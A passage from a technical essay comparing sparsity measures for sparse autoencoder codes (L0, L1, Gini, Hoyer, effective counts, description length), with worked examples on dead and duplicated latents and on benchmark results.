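Scaling is the easiest property to defend, because activation size varies between models, layers and even tokens in one layer for reasons unrelated to sparsity. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that about 0.8% of the activations in the early and middle Qwen layers it tested had norms more than 20 times the median. If the codes for those tokens had an L1 100 times the usual value, they would make up 45% of the average L1. A scale-free measure gives every token the same weight. Hurley and Rickard also wanted a measure that would not change when coefficients were "louder or quieter".

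Researchers who use L1 have to control for scale in other ways. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* compares L1 values only within the same model, layer and token position. Chaudhry and colleagues rescale each activation vector to length 1 before encoding it. This makes L1 scale-free if the active directions have length 1, are at right angles to each other, and reconstruct the input exactly without an offset. The code's L2 is then also 1, so L1 equals L1/L2, the square root of the effective count. In a wide dictionary the directions overlap, so this is only an approximation.

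### Dead latents

Each dead latent adds a zero to every code, so the babies property rewards it. The earlier rule for how appended zeros raise the Gini index follows from Hurley and Rickard's formula, in which the kth smallest of N entries has the weight (N − k + ½)/N. After we add m zeros, the zeros take the first m ranks, so the old kth entry has rank k + m in a vector of length N + m. Its new weight is

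(N + m − (k + m) + ½)/(N + m) = (N − k + ½)/(N + m)

Every old weight has therefore shrunk by the factor N/(N + m). The zeros contribute nothing to the weighted sum, and L1 is unchanged, so

new G = 1 − (1 − G) × N/(N + m)

For the code (0, 3, 0, 0, 1, 0), G is 0.75. Adding six dead latents raises G to 1 − 0.25 × 6/12 = 0.875, although a person still has to read the same two active latents.

Large dictionaries can contain many dead latents. Gao and colleagues cite a dictionary of 34 million latents, of which 12 million were alive. Deleting the other 22 million would not change any reconstruction on the data used to identify them as dead, but it would multiply 1 − G by 2.8 for every code. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in their own dictionary of 16 million. But in a 2026 test by Chaudhry and colleagues on artificial data with strongly overlapping directions, more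 than 95% of the latents died when TopK was used without countermeasures.

At a fixed width, dead latents don't affect the Gini index. Two codes of length 16,000 with the same non-zero entries get the same score, however many of their zeros come from dead latents. The index rewards dead latents only when widths differ, for example if a researcher doubles the width and all the extra latents die. Excluding dead latents only partly fixes this, because a latent that fires on one token in 500,000 would pass a cutoff of one in a million and still add a zero to almost every code.

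The argument for the babies property is stronger when the extra latents are alive. Choosing 50 latents from 64,000 is more selective than choosing 50 from 16,000, and the additional inactive latents rule out more concepts. But the extra choice also makes reconstruction easier. Gao and colleagues say that comparing errors across widths isn't fair, because a wider dictionary has a looser information bottleneck. A score that corrects for this should get worse with width, whereas a measure with the babies property improves. Description length does get worse, because identifying 50 active latents takes about 484 bits at width 16,000 and 584 bits at width 64,000.

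### Duplicated latents

To apply cloning to a dictionary, we replace every latent with two copies that have the same direction and half the activation. In a ReLU autoencoder, we do this by halving the encoder weights and bias of each copy. With TopK, we also have to double k. The two copies add up to the original contribution, so every reconstruction stays the same. For example, the toy code (0, 3, 0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0, 1.5, 0, 0, 0.5, 0, 0, 1.5, 0, 0, 0.5, 0).

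| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | 2 | 4 |
| Effective count, (L1/L2)² | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| Entropy count, e^H | 1.75 | 3.51 |
| L1 | 4 | 4 |
| Hoyer | 0.817 | 0.680 |
| Gini | 0.750 | 0.750 |

The person reading the code now has to look up four latents instead of two and learns nothing more from them. The counts double, as they should, but the Gini index doesn't change, and Hoyer's ratio would barely change at realistic widths.

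Training is unlikely to produce exact copies of a whole dictionary, but partial redundancy is a known problem. *C²R* (2026) adds a training penalty against it and argues that when several redundant latents share one feature, the p-norm of their activations exceeds that of a single latent. If the latents have the same direction and divide the activation between them, this is true only for p below 1. Splitting an activation of 3 equally between two latents raises the p-norm from 3 to 6 at p = 0.5, leaves it at 3 at p = 1, and lowers it to 2.1 at p = 2.

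Unlike the Gini index, L0 and L1 also add up across features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) assumes that each latent fires for only one feature, and shows that an L0 or L1 penalty is then the sum of separate penalties for the features present. For example, if one feature uses three latents at once and another uses one, L0 is 3 + 1 = 4.

A measure that scores one code at a time cannot detect redundancy spread across inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a yes-or-no attribute of position in GPT-2 small that is distributed over at least ten latents. These latents fire on small, mostly separate sets of prompts, with no pattern a person could recognize. On a typical prompt only one of the ten is active, so L0 is no higher than it would be with a single good latent. The other nine add zeros to the code, which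 raises the Gini index slightly.

### Splitting one latent into several

Duplication splits every latent into equal halves, but uneven splits matter too. A recent result from economics covers them, because one person can hold money unevenly across many accounts. A Bitcoin owner, for example, can have any number of addresses, so the Gini index of 0.88 that led some commentators to call Bitcoin extremely unequal may not reflect inequality between owners. In *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity*, Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues (2025) asked which inequality measures stay the same however owners divide their wealth among accounts.

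They proved that such a measure can depend only on the total. The main step is short. Any list of balances might belong to a single owner, so its score must equal the score of that one owner's total:

S([c₁, …, c_N]) = S([c₁ + … + c_N])

A measure whose score doesn't change when an entry is split can't satisfy Robin Hood. The vectors [0.5, 0.5] and [0.9, 0.1] both split a total of 1, so they must score the same, but a Robin Hood transfer turns the second into the first and must lower S. If we also require scaling, all totals score the same and the measure is constant. Adding cloning doesn't change this, because cloning a vector is the same as splitting each entry equally and then doubling every entry.

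A dictionary can split one concept among several latents with the same direction. Among the measures compared here, only L1 is unchanged by every such split, but it fails the scaling property. A useful scale-free score therefore has to depend on how the dictionary divides its concepts. This dependence is no drawback when measuring the work of reading a code, because a split gives the reader more latents and should make the score worse.

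The Gini index can wrongly rate a code as sparser when it has more active latents. In an example from Yaish and colleagues, one owner in (10, 10) splits 10 into 9 and 1, producing (10, 9, 1). The Gini index rises from 0 to 0.3, even though L0 rises from 2 to 3 and the effective count from 2 to 2.2.

We can see why by making the change in two steps. Appending a zero gives (10, 10, 0), and moving 1 from a 10 to the zero gives (10, 9, 1). The first step raises the Gini index from 0 to 0.333. The second is a Robin Hood transfer, which lowers the index only to 0.3. The first step doesn't change an effective count, and the second makes it worse. This holds for every measure that satisfies Robin Hood and is unaffected by appended zeros, so these measures penalize every split.

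Penalizing splits also rewards mergers, and some mergers are harmful. Suppose that one latent represents "starts with C" and another represents "Canada". If the direction of the "Canada" latent comes to include the direction for "starts with C", the general latent can be inactive on that word. L0 falls by one and the reconstruction is unchanged, but the general latent now misses a word it should cover. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* constructs a case where this effect, called absorption, lowers the sparsity penalty without affecting reconstruction. The construction shows that a worse dictionary can have a lower L0, but it covers only one simple family of dictionaries, so it doesn't prove that the best dictionary overall would absorb features.

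### Dominant and faint activations

The Robin Hood and Bill Gates properties both reward codes in which one activation is much larger than the others, so a code can score as sparser when another latent switches on. Going from (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 10, 0, 0, 0) adds a latent to interpret, but the effective count falls from 2 to 1.41 and the entropy count from 2 to 1.76, while the Gini index rises from 0.67 to 0.75. These scores make sense only if the two small activations have become unimportant.

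Evidence suggests that small activations often carry information. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, using four TopK autoencoders with k = 32, trained on the small language model SmolLM2. They showed a person or a language model five short texts, four of which activated a given latent, and asked which was the odd one out. The four activating texts always came from the same tenth of the latent's activation strengths. People were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time for the strongest activations, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was up to 20% lower for the weakest tenth than for the strongest, but still well above chance. For the most interpretable latents, it stayed above 75% even for the weakest activations.

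These activations are weak relative to the same latent's values on other inputs, whereas Robin Hood compares different latents on one input. A latent whose values are always small could be at its strongest and still be the smallest entry in the code. The autoencoders had also already discarded the weakest values, so the test provides little evidence about the faint activations in ReLU codes.

Experiments by Gao and colleagues suggest that discounting small values is more reasonable for ReLU codes than for TopK codes. When they kept fewer than k latents in trained TopK autoencoders, the reconstruction error kept falling as they restored latents up to k, so even the smallest active latents improved the reconstruction. They also generated simple token patterns to explain when latents fire. At the same width and a similar L0, the share of a latent's activations that the patterns caught was more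 than 1.5 times as large for TopK as for ReLU, and precision was only slightly lower. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that ReLU latents have more spurious activations.

A large activation can also hide the part of a code we want to read. In the middle layers of the models studied in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, 70–99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction, which the models use to manage attention. Suppose one latent represents this direction with an activation of 1,000, and 63 others describe the rest of the input with activations of 1. The effective count is 1.13. If we remove the direction before encoding, as the paper proposes, the other 63 latents stay the same, but the effective count rises to 63, while L0 only falls from 64 to 63.

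The part of the activation outside the dominant direction also matters to the model. The paper's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. In some models, removing the dominant direction before encoding and restoring it afterwards reduced the damage from replacing activations with reconstructions by up to 44% at the same k.

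Magnitudes contain some information that L0 misses. At tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in the standard autoencoders for three of the models were at least slightly aligned with the dominant direction, and each training run used a different set. In GPT-2, adding an L1 penalty to TopK barely changed average L0 (from 64.00 to 63.47) or the error outside the dominant direction. But among the 50 latents with the largest effect on the model, the share that recurred in other training runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%.

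This is probably because a latent pointing only partly along the dominant direction needs a larger activation to contribute the same amount. If the cosine of the angle is 0.2, the activation has to be five times as large. L1 can therefore distinguish two solutions that L0 scores equally. This is a good reason to report L1 alongside L0, with decoder directions of length 1. It isn't a reason to prefer concentration indices, because the solutions differ in total activation, not in how unequal the entries are.

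### A dense background

Rising tide applies when the same small amount is added to every latent's activation. If we add 0.1 to every latent on every input, each reconstruction shifts by the same vector, 0.1 times the sum of all the decoder directions. Subtracting this vector from the decoder's fixed offset restores the original reconstructions. A sparsity score should get worse because the added activation makes every latent active without carrying any information about the input.

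The toy code becomes (0.1, 3.1, 0.1, 0.1, 1.1, 0.1). L0 changes most, rising from 2 to 6 as it did in the earlier noise test. The effective count rises only from 1.60 to 1.95, and the Gini index falls from 0.75 to 0.65.

How much the score should change depends on how a person would read such a code. Someone who noticed the constant background could subtract it and read only two latents, while someone who looked up every non-zero entry would have to read all six. TopK and JumpReLU remove small values, so the question mostly doesn't arise for them.

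### The case for comparing relative to width

The arguments so far against cloning and babies assume that we are counting what a person has to read. Hurley and Rickard instead wanted to compare vectors of different lengths, and thought that a vector should not count as more or less sparse "simply because it has more coefficients than another set". This is sensible for a signal sampled at two resolutions, because doubling the number of samples roughly doubles the number of large ones without making the signal any less sparse.

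We may want to know what share of a dictionary's capacity each input uses, or we may have only part of a dictionary. In a random tenth of the latents, the fraction that is active should be about the same as in the whole dictionary, while L0 will be about a tenth as large. A measure that satisfies cloning suits this kind of sampling.

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, compare dictionaries of different widths while holding the ratio of active latents to width constant. They used k = 64 at a width of about 16,000, 128 at 32,000 and 256 at 65,000. If the active values were equal, the Gini index would be 0.996 at all three widths. They wanted a dictionary that still works when a user keeps only its first latents, since halving the width halves the computation needed for encoding. Holding the ratio constant is a fair way to study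 how performance changes as a dictionary shrinks, but a person reading codes from the widest dictionary has four times as many latents to look up as with the narrowest. Peter and Søgaard call the best way to measure sparsity an open question, citing Hurley and Rickard.

Reporting L0 with the width N gives readers both the number of active latents and, by dividing L0 by N, the fraction that are active. Readers can't recover the number of active latents from a Gini index G, even if they know the width, because N × (1 − G) gives only an effective count.

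### Measures that work as counts

For counting, then, we want a measure that doesn't depend on scale or dead latents, doubles when we duplicate every latent at half strength, and never improves when another latent switches on. The table shows which measures meet these requirements. It includes a count of the entries above a fixed threshold, which leaves out faint activations but fails the duplication requirement. With a threshold of 0.1, an activation of 0.15 counts once, but two copies at half strength don't count at all.

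| Measure | Ignores scale | Ignores dead latents | Doubles with duplication | Never improves when a latent switches on | Needs decoder lengths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| L0/N | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Count above a fixed threshold | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| L1 | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Lp at p = 0.5 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| (L1/L2)² and e^H | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
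| N × (1 − Gini) | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Hoyer | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Gini, Theil and PQ Index | yes | no | no | no | yes |

Only L0 meets all four requirements, at the price of giving a faint activation the same weight as a strong one.

The last column shows which measures require multiplying each activation by the length of its decoder direction first, because rescaling a single latent would otherwise change them. L0 doesn't require this once the code is fixed, but decoder lengths can affect which latents are active. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of 256 autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, multiplies activations by these lengths when selecting the TopK. If one latent has an activation of 5 and a direction of length 0.1, and another has an activation of 2 and a direction of length 1, ordinary TopK ranks the first higher, but this version ranks the second higher because it contributes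 more to the reconstruction.

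## Example codes scored by every measure

Three example codes show how much the choice of measure matters at realistic widths. Code A has 50 active latents, each with activation 1, in a dictionary of width 16,384. Code B has 100 active latents, each with activation 1, in a dictionary of width 65,536. Code C has the same width and L0 as A, but one of its active latents has activation 50 and the other 49 have activation 1. All decoder directions have length 1.

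| Score | A | B | C | Sparser of A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | 50 | 100 | 50 | A |
| L0/N | 0.31% | 0.15% | 0.31% | B |
| L1 | 50 | 100 | 99 | A |
| Gini | 0.9969 | 0.9985 | 0.9984 | B |
| Theil | 5.79 | 6.49 | 7.08 | B |
| Hoyer | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.992 | B |
| PQ Index (p = 1, q = 2) | 0.945 | 0.961 | 0.985 | B |
| N × (1 − Gini) | 50 | 100 | 25.7 | A |
| e^H | 50 | 100 | 13.7 | A |
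| (L1/L2)² | 50 | 100 | 3.8 | A |
| L1 / largest entry | 50 | 100 | 2.0 | A |
| Bits to name the active latents | 486 | 1,075 | 486 | A |

### Working out the scores

A and B are easy to score because their active latents are equal. Every effective count then equals L0, and the Gini index is the share of zeros:

A: 1 − 50/16,384 = 0.9969

B: 1 − 100/65,536 = 0.9985

For Hoyer's ratio, √N is 128 for A and 256 for B, and L1/L2 is √50 = 7.07 for A and √100 = 10 for B:

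A: (128 − 7.07)/127 = 0.952

B: (256 − 10)/255 = 0.965

A person reading B has to look up twice as many latents as a person reading A, but B scores as sparser on both the Gini index and Hoyer's ratio because it is four times as wide. B could have up to 199 equal activations and still score as sparser than A on the Gini index, or up to 173 on Hoyer's ratio.

Code C has an L1 of 50 + 49 = 99 and a sum of squares of 2,500 + 49 = 2,549. The count of order 2 is therefore 99²/2,549 = 3.8, and L1 divided by the largest entry is 99/50 = 2.0. For the entropy count, the large activation has a share of 0.505 and each small one has a share of 1/99:

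H = 0.505 × ln(1/0.505) + 0.495 × ln 99 = 0.345 + 2.274 = 2.619

and e^2.619 is 13.7.

The quickest way to get C's Gini index is the formula in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, which multiplies the ith smallest of n entries by 2i − n − 1, adds up the results and divides by n times the total. Among the 50 active latents, the largest has a weight of 49 and the weights of the others add up to −49. Their Gini index is

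(50 × 49 − 1 × 49)/(50 × 99) = 0.485

This gives an effective count of 50 × (1 − 0.485) = 25.7, and a Gini index for the whole code of 1 − 25.7/16,384 = 0.9984.

The effective counts for C range from 2.0 to 25.7, so an effective count means little unless we know which one it is. A count of 3.8 doesn't mean that four latents are enough, since the four largest activations of C make up only 53 of its 99 units.

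### Why Gini scores crowd near 1

By the earlier formula, 1 − G is the share of active latents, k/N, multiplied by 1 − G for the active latents alone. With 50 active latents at width 16,384, the first factor is about 0.003. The second ranges from 1/50, when one activation is far larger than the rest, to 1, when all are equal. So every such code scores between 0.99695 and 0.99994, which rounds to 1.00 at two decimals.

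Codes B and C score 0.99847 and 0.99843, nearly a tie, although C has half as many active latents and one of them holds half of C's total. The Theil index, which also has all six properties, rates C as clearly sparser. The properties allow either ranking because the two codes' Lorenz curves cross.

Hoyer's ratio crowds less near 1 than the Gini index does because it depends on the square root of the share of active latents. At width 16,384, going from 50 equal activations to 500 lowers Hoyer's ratio from 0.952 to 0.832, but lowers the Gini index only from 0.997 to 0.969. Reporting 1 − G would make the differences easier to see (0.0031 for A and 0.0015 for B), but B would still score as sparser than A unless we also multiplied by N.

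### Bits to name the active latents

The score in the last row of the table gets worse as width increases. It is the number of bits needed to tell someone who already has the dictionary which latents are active. With a width of 16,384, or 2^14, each latent's number takes 14 bits, so a list of 50 takes 700. The order of the list doesn't matter, and the same 50 latents can be listed in 50! orders, so we can save log₂(50!) ≈ 214 bits, which leaves 486. For B, the same calculation gives 1,600 − 525 = 1,075 bits.

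In general, the number of bits needed to name the k active latents is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose k latents from N. This formula treats all sets of k latents as equally likely, so a scheme that gives common latents shorter names could use fewer bits on average.

B's extra 589 bits might still be justified if B reconstructs the activation better. By the earlier rule, halving the typical error saves about one bit per entry of the activation. A GPT-2 activation has 768 entries, so 589 bits is 0.77 bits per entry, and B's squared error would have to be about a third of A's to save that many bits. It would have to be slightly lower still to offset the bits needed for the values of B's 50 extra latents.

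*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) measures a description length for activations of the vision model DINOv3, and the largest part of it is the number of bits needed to name the active units. The paper compares dictionaries this way because reconstruction improved with every increase in width or in the number of active units. Its dictionaries group directions into blocks that switch on together, so only the blocks have to be named. If A's 50 latents came as 25 blocks of two, chosen from 8,192 blocks, naming them would take 241 bits instead of 486. L0 would still be 50, although a person could look up 25 blocks instead of 50 latents. In the paper, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions.

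### Perfect scores for a meaningless dictionary

A code with one active latent gets the best possible score for its width on every sparsity measure in the table. This includes codes from the infinitely wide dictionary that Gao and colleagues describe, which reconstructs every input but doesn't help explain any of them. The measures are computed from the code alone, so they don't distinguish such a dictionary from a good one.

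Description length is meant to help here. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, use a simple upper bound on the bits needed for one code:

L0 × (bits per value + log₂ N)

A public autoencoder for GPT-2 has an L0 of 65 and a width of about 25,000. At 7 bits per value, the bound is 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits per token, compared with 7 × 768 = 5,376 for sending the raw activation. At the opposite extreme, a hypothetical autoencoder has a latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, identifying one latent takes 128 × log₂(50,257) = 1,999 bits.

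Ayonrinde and colleagues give a total of 13,993 bits for this extreme, but they seem to have multiplied the 1,999 bits by 7 instead of adding 7. Their own formula gives 2,006. That is still more than the ordinary autoencoder's 1,405, but the comparison is much closer than they suggest, because the ordinary autoencoder misses 7% of the variance. An exact reconstruction may justify the extra 601 bits. The extreme dictionary is impractical because sending the dictionary itself takes too many bits, which the per-token figure leaves out. Fel and colleagues include those bits, spread over all the tokens.

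Ayonrinde and colleagues also give an example in which L0 and description length rank two slightly different dictionaries differently. Suppose two features each appear on 10% of inputs, either independently or usually together. One dictionary has a latent for each feature. The other has three latents, one for the first feature alone, one for the second alone, and one for both together. If the description length of each latent is the entropy of whether it is on or off, the results are as follows.

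| How often both features appear | Dictionary | Mean L0 | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of inputs (independent) | two latents | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1% of inputs (independent) | three latents | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 9% of inputs | two latents | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 9% of inputs | three latents | 0.11 | 0.60 |

L0 always favors the third latent. Description length favors it only when the two features appear together often enough to make it useful.

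They tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. Wide dictionaries with a low L0 learned something close to whole digits, and narrow ones with a high L0 learned small dots. The shortest description came from a dictionary in between, whose latents looked like pen strokes. This is an encouraging result on a simple dataset. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that the method needs autoencoders with nearly equal error, so it can't pick the best L0 at a given width.

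### When the correct dictionary loses

The problem also occurs in much narrower dictionaries, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment with 50 known features showed earlier. A small case from their proof shows why a dictionary with mixed latents can beat the correct one when L0 is too low.

In this example, two features are at right angles, each with a size of 1. The first appears alone on 40% of inputs, both appear on another 40%, and neither appears on the rest. The code can have at most one active latent per input. The correct dictionary, with one latent per feature, leaves out a feature whenever both appear, so its average squared error is 0.4. If the second latent instead points halfway between the two features, it reconstructs the inputs with both features exactly, the first latent reconstructs the inputs with only the first feature, and the error is zero.

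Both dictionaries produce codes with at most one active latent, and they have an active latent on the same inputs. Every scale-free measure therefore gives them the same scores, so replacing L0 with the Gini index or an effective count would not have revealed the mixed latent. The problem is that the code was required to be sparser than the features themselves.

The mixing also happens when features tend not to appear together. In a version with five features, the first was negatively correlated with the other four. An L0 slightly below the true value gave the latents for those four a negative component of the first feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that a latent for French poetry could contain a negative component of Harry Potter in the same way, because the two topics rarely appear in the same text.

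Training with too low an L0 causes errors that persist after the L0 is corrected. When training on the 50 features started with an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to the true value of 11, the autoencoder still learned the correct features. When training started at 2 and raised the L0 to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

For real language models, nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the decoder, rather than the code, to help estimate it. They measure the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions. Latents that mix the same features point in similar directions, so this average should be lowest near the correct L0, as it was in their artificial data. They trained autoencoders of width 32,768 on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both, the average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents to detect a known concept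 also did best at an L0 of about 200.

An L0 of 200 is four times that of code A and well above that of many public autoencoders. The evidence for 200 is modest. On one Gemma layer, the average cosine was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so it is more useful for ruling out values that are far too low than for finding the best one. On another layer, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others, in which case no single value would suit them all.

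### A benchmark with a known L0

*SynthSAEBench* repeats this kind of test on a larger scale. Its artificial activations have 768 entries and come from 16,384 known features, of which 34 are active on average. Some features are correlated, and some can be active only when a more general one is. The recommended autoencoder has 4,096 latents, on the assumption that real autoencoders also have fewer latents than the model has features.

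The best L0 for such a narrow dictionary can be lower than the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained 25 latents on data with 50 features. The 25 most common features had an average L0 of 7.6, compared with 11 for all 50, and the latents were cleanest at an L0 near 7.6. *SynthSAEBench* likewise uses an L0 of 25, below the true 34, as a good setting for most designs.

The benchmark compares five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each contribution before picking the next, had the best reconstruction, but its latents matched the known features poorly. The Matryoshka design, which trains the first part of the dictionary to work without the rest, reconstructed poorly, but its latents matched the features best. Choosing a design by reconstruction error at a matched L0 would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one. When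 the experimenters put the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, matching pursuit reconstructed even better while its latents got worse, apparently because it was exploiting the overlaps.

No design recovered the features fully. Each latent was tested as a detector for its closest feature and scored by F1, which combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) and recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present). The best average F1 was about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained on the known answers. Raising L0 improved recall but lowered precision, so the best L0 depends partly on whether missed features or false alarms do more harm.

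When the features varied more in strength, F1 fell for every design, because weak features became hard to tell apart from overlap with other features. It is therefore reasonable to discount faint activations somewhat, but this result is little help in deciding which effective count discounts them by the right amount.

### Codes with a fixed number of active latents

TopK normally fixes L0 at k, so codes A and C could both come from the same autoencoder with k = 50. Codes from that autoencoder can have an effective count anywhere from 1 to 50.

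L0 can still fall below k because many TopK encoders also set negative values to zero, even those among the k largest. Gao and colleagues found that the k largest values are almost always positive for reasonable choices of k, but *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the kth largest is often negative as k grows. Measuring L0 is therefore safer than assuming it equals k.

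They also found that raising k makes latents less stable under rephrasing, which reconstruction error doesn't measure. They rephrased texts without changing the meaning and checked whether latents that were active on the original stayed active. In GPT-2, for latents that fire on 0.5–5% of inputs, the probability of staying active fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.497 at k = 128. Dictionary width made almost no difference. Over the same range of k, the squared error of the widest dictionary fell from 1.35 to 0.89. Latents close to the cutoff were the most likely to become inactive, and a larger k puts more latents close to it. A low L0 can mix features together, but raising it can make rarer latents unreliable.

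In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) address the more direct question of whether concentrated codes are better when k is fixed. They trained TopK autoencoders on three image models with two different penalties. They applied the first, L1/L2, to the activations before TopK selection, which lowers the effective count. They applied the second, L1, only to the latents that TopK rejects, which left the selected activations almost unchanged. They judged the latents by the similarity of the images that activated them.

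Both penalties usually improved the latents without hurting reconstruction, but the second helped more in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and k. For one image model at k = 32, the average similarity score rose from 0.346 to 0.414 with the L1/L2 penalty and to 0.474 with the second. Concentration therefore can't be the main reason the latents improved, and the dictionary with the lower effective count isn't necessarily the better one.

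Concentration had other benefits. With the L1/L2 penalty, reconstruction suffered less when the researchers kept fewer than k latents, and classifiers needed fewer of the largest activations to recognize an image. But the penalty also tended to leave more latents dead, in one case raising the number from 140 to 254 out of 8,192.

The fixed-k problem is worst for binary codes. If exactly k entries are 1 and the rest are 0, every measure in the opening table gives every code the same score. *Binary Sparse Codes* (Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert, 2026) therefore measures how evenly a whole dataset uses the entries. It calculates each entry's share of all activations in the dataset, takes the entropy of those shares and divides it by the maximum possible entropy. This applies the entropy count to how often entries are active instead of how strongly.

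Each of their codes has 1,024 entries, 16 of them active. An entropy of 0.601 corresponds to 64 entries used equally often across the dataset, and 0.998 corresponds to about 1,010. Entropy can detect a code that keeps reusing the same few entries, which L0 cannot. But it doesn't measure quality either, because codes drawn at random, without using the input, score highest.

### What to report

Sparsity results for an autoencoder should start with the measured L0 and its spread, since two dictionaries with the same mean L0 can differ greatly in how much it varies across tokens. Chaudhry and colleagues report the mean, the standard deviation, and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. They count a latent as active only if its activation is above a small threshold, and any such threshold should be reported too.

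The width comes next, with the number of dead latents and the rule for calling them dead. Huang and colleagues count a latent as alive if it is positive on at least one activation in their data, while Gao and colleagues count it as dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. The width can also overstate how much of the dictionary is in use. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) counted the latents that were still active on at least one input after a cutoff removed weak activations. In TopK autoencoders for images, that number grew more slowly than the width.

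If activations vary in size, an effective count is a useful addition to L0, as long as the report gives its order. Code C has a count of 13.7 at order 1 and 3.8 at order 2. The count also depends on how it is averaged over tokens. If one token has 10 equal activations and another has 90, averaging their counts gives 50, but averaging L1/L2 and then squaring gives 40. Calculating the count for each token and then averaging keeps it comparable with the mean L0.

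Finally, the report should explain how it scales the activations, including whether it multiplies them by the lengths of the decoder directions. Suppose the strongest latent in code C had a decoder direction 1/50 as long as the others. All 50 latents would then contribute equally to the reconstruction, and multiplying by the lengths would turn C into A. The count of order 2 would rise from 3.8 to 50, even though the autoencoder's behavior would not change.
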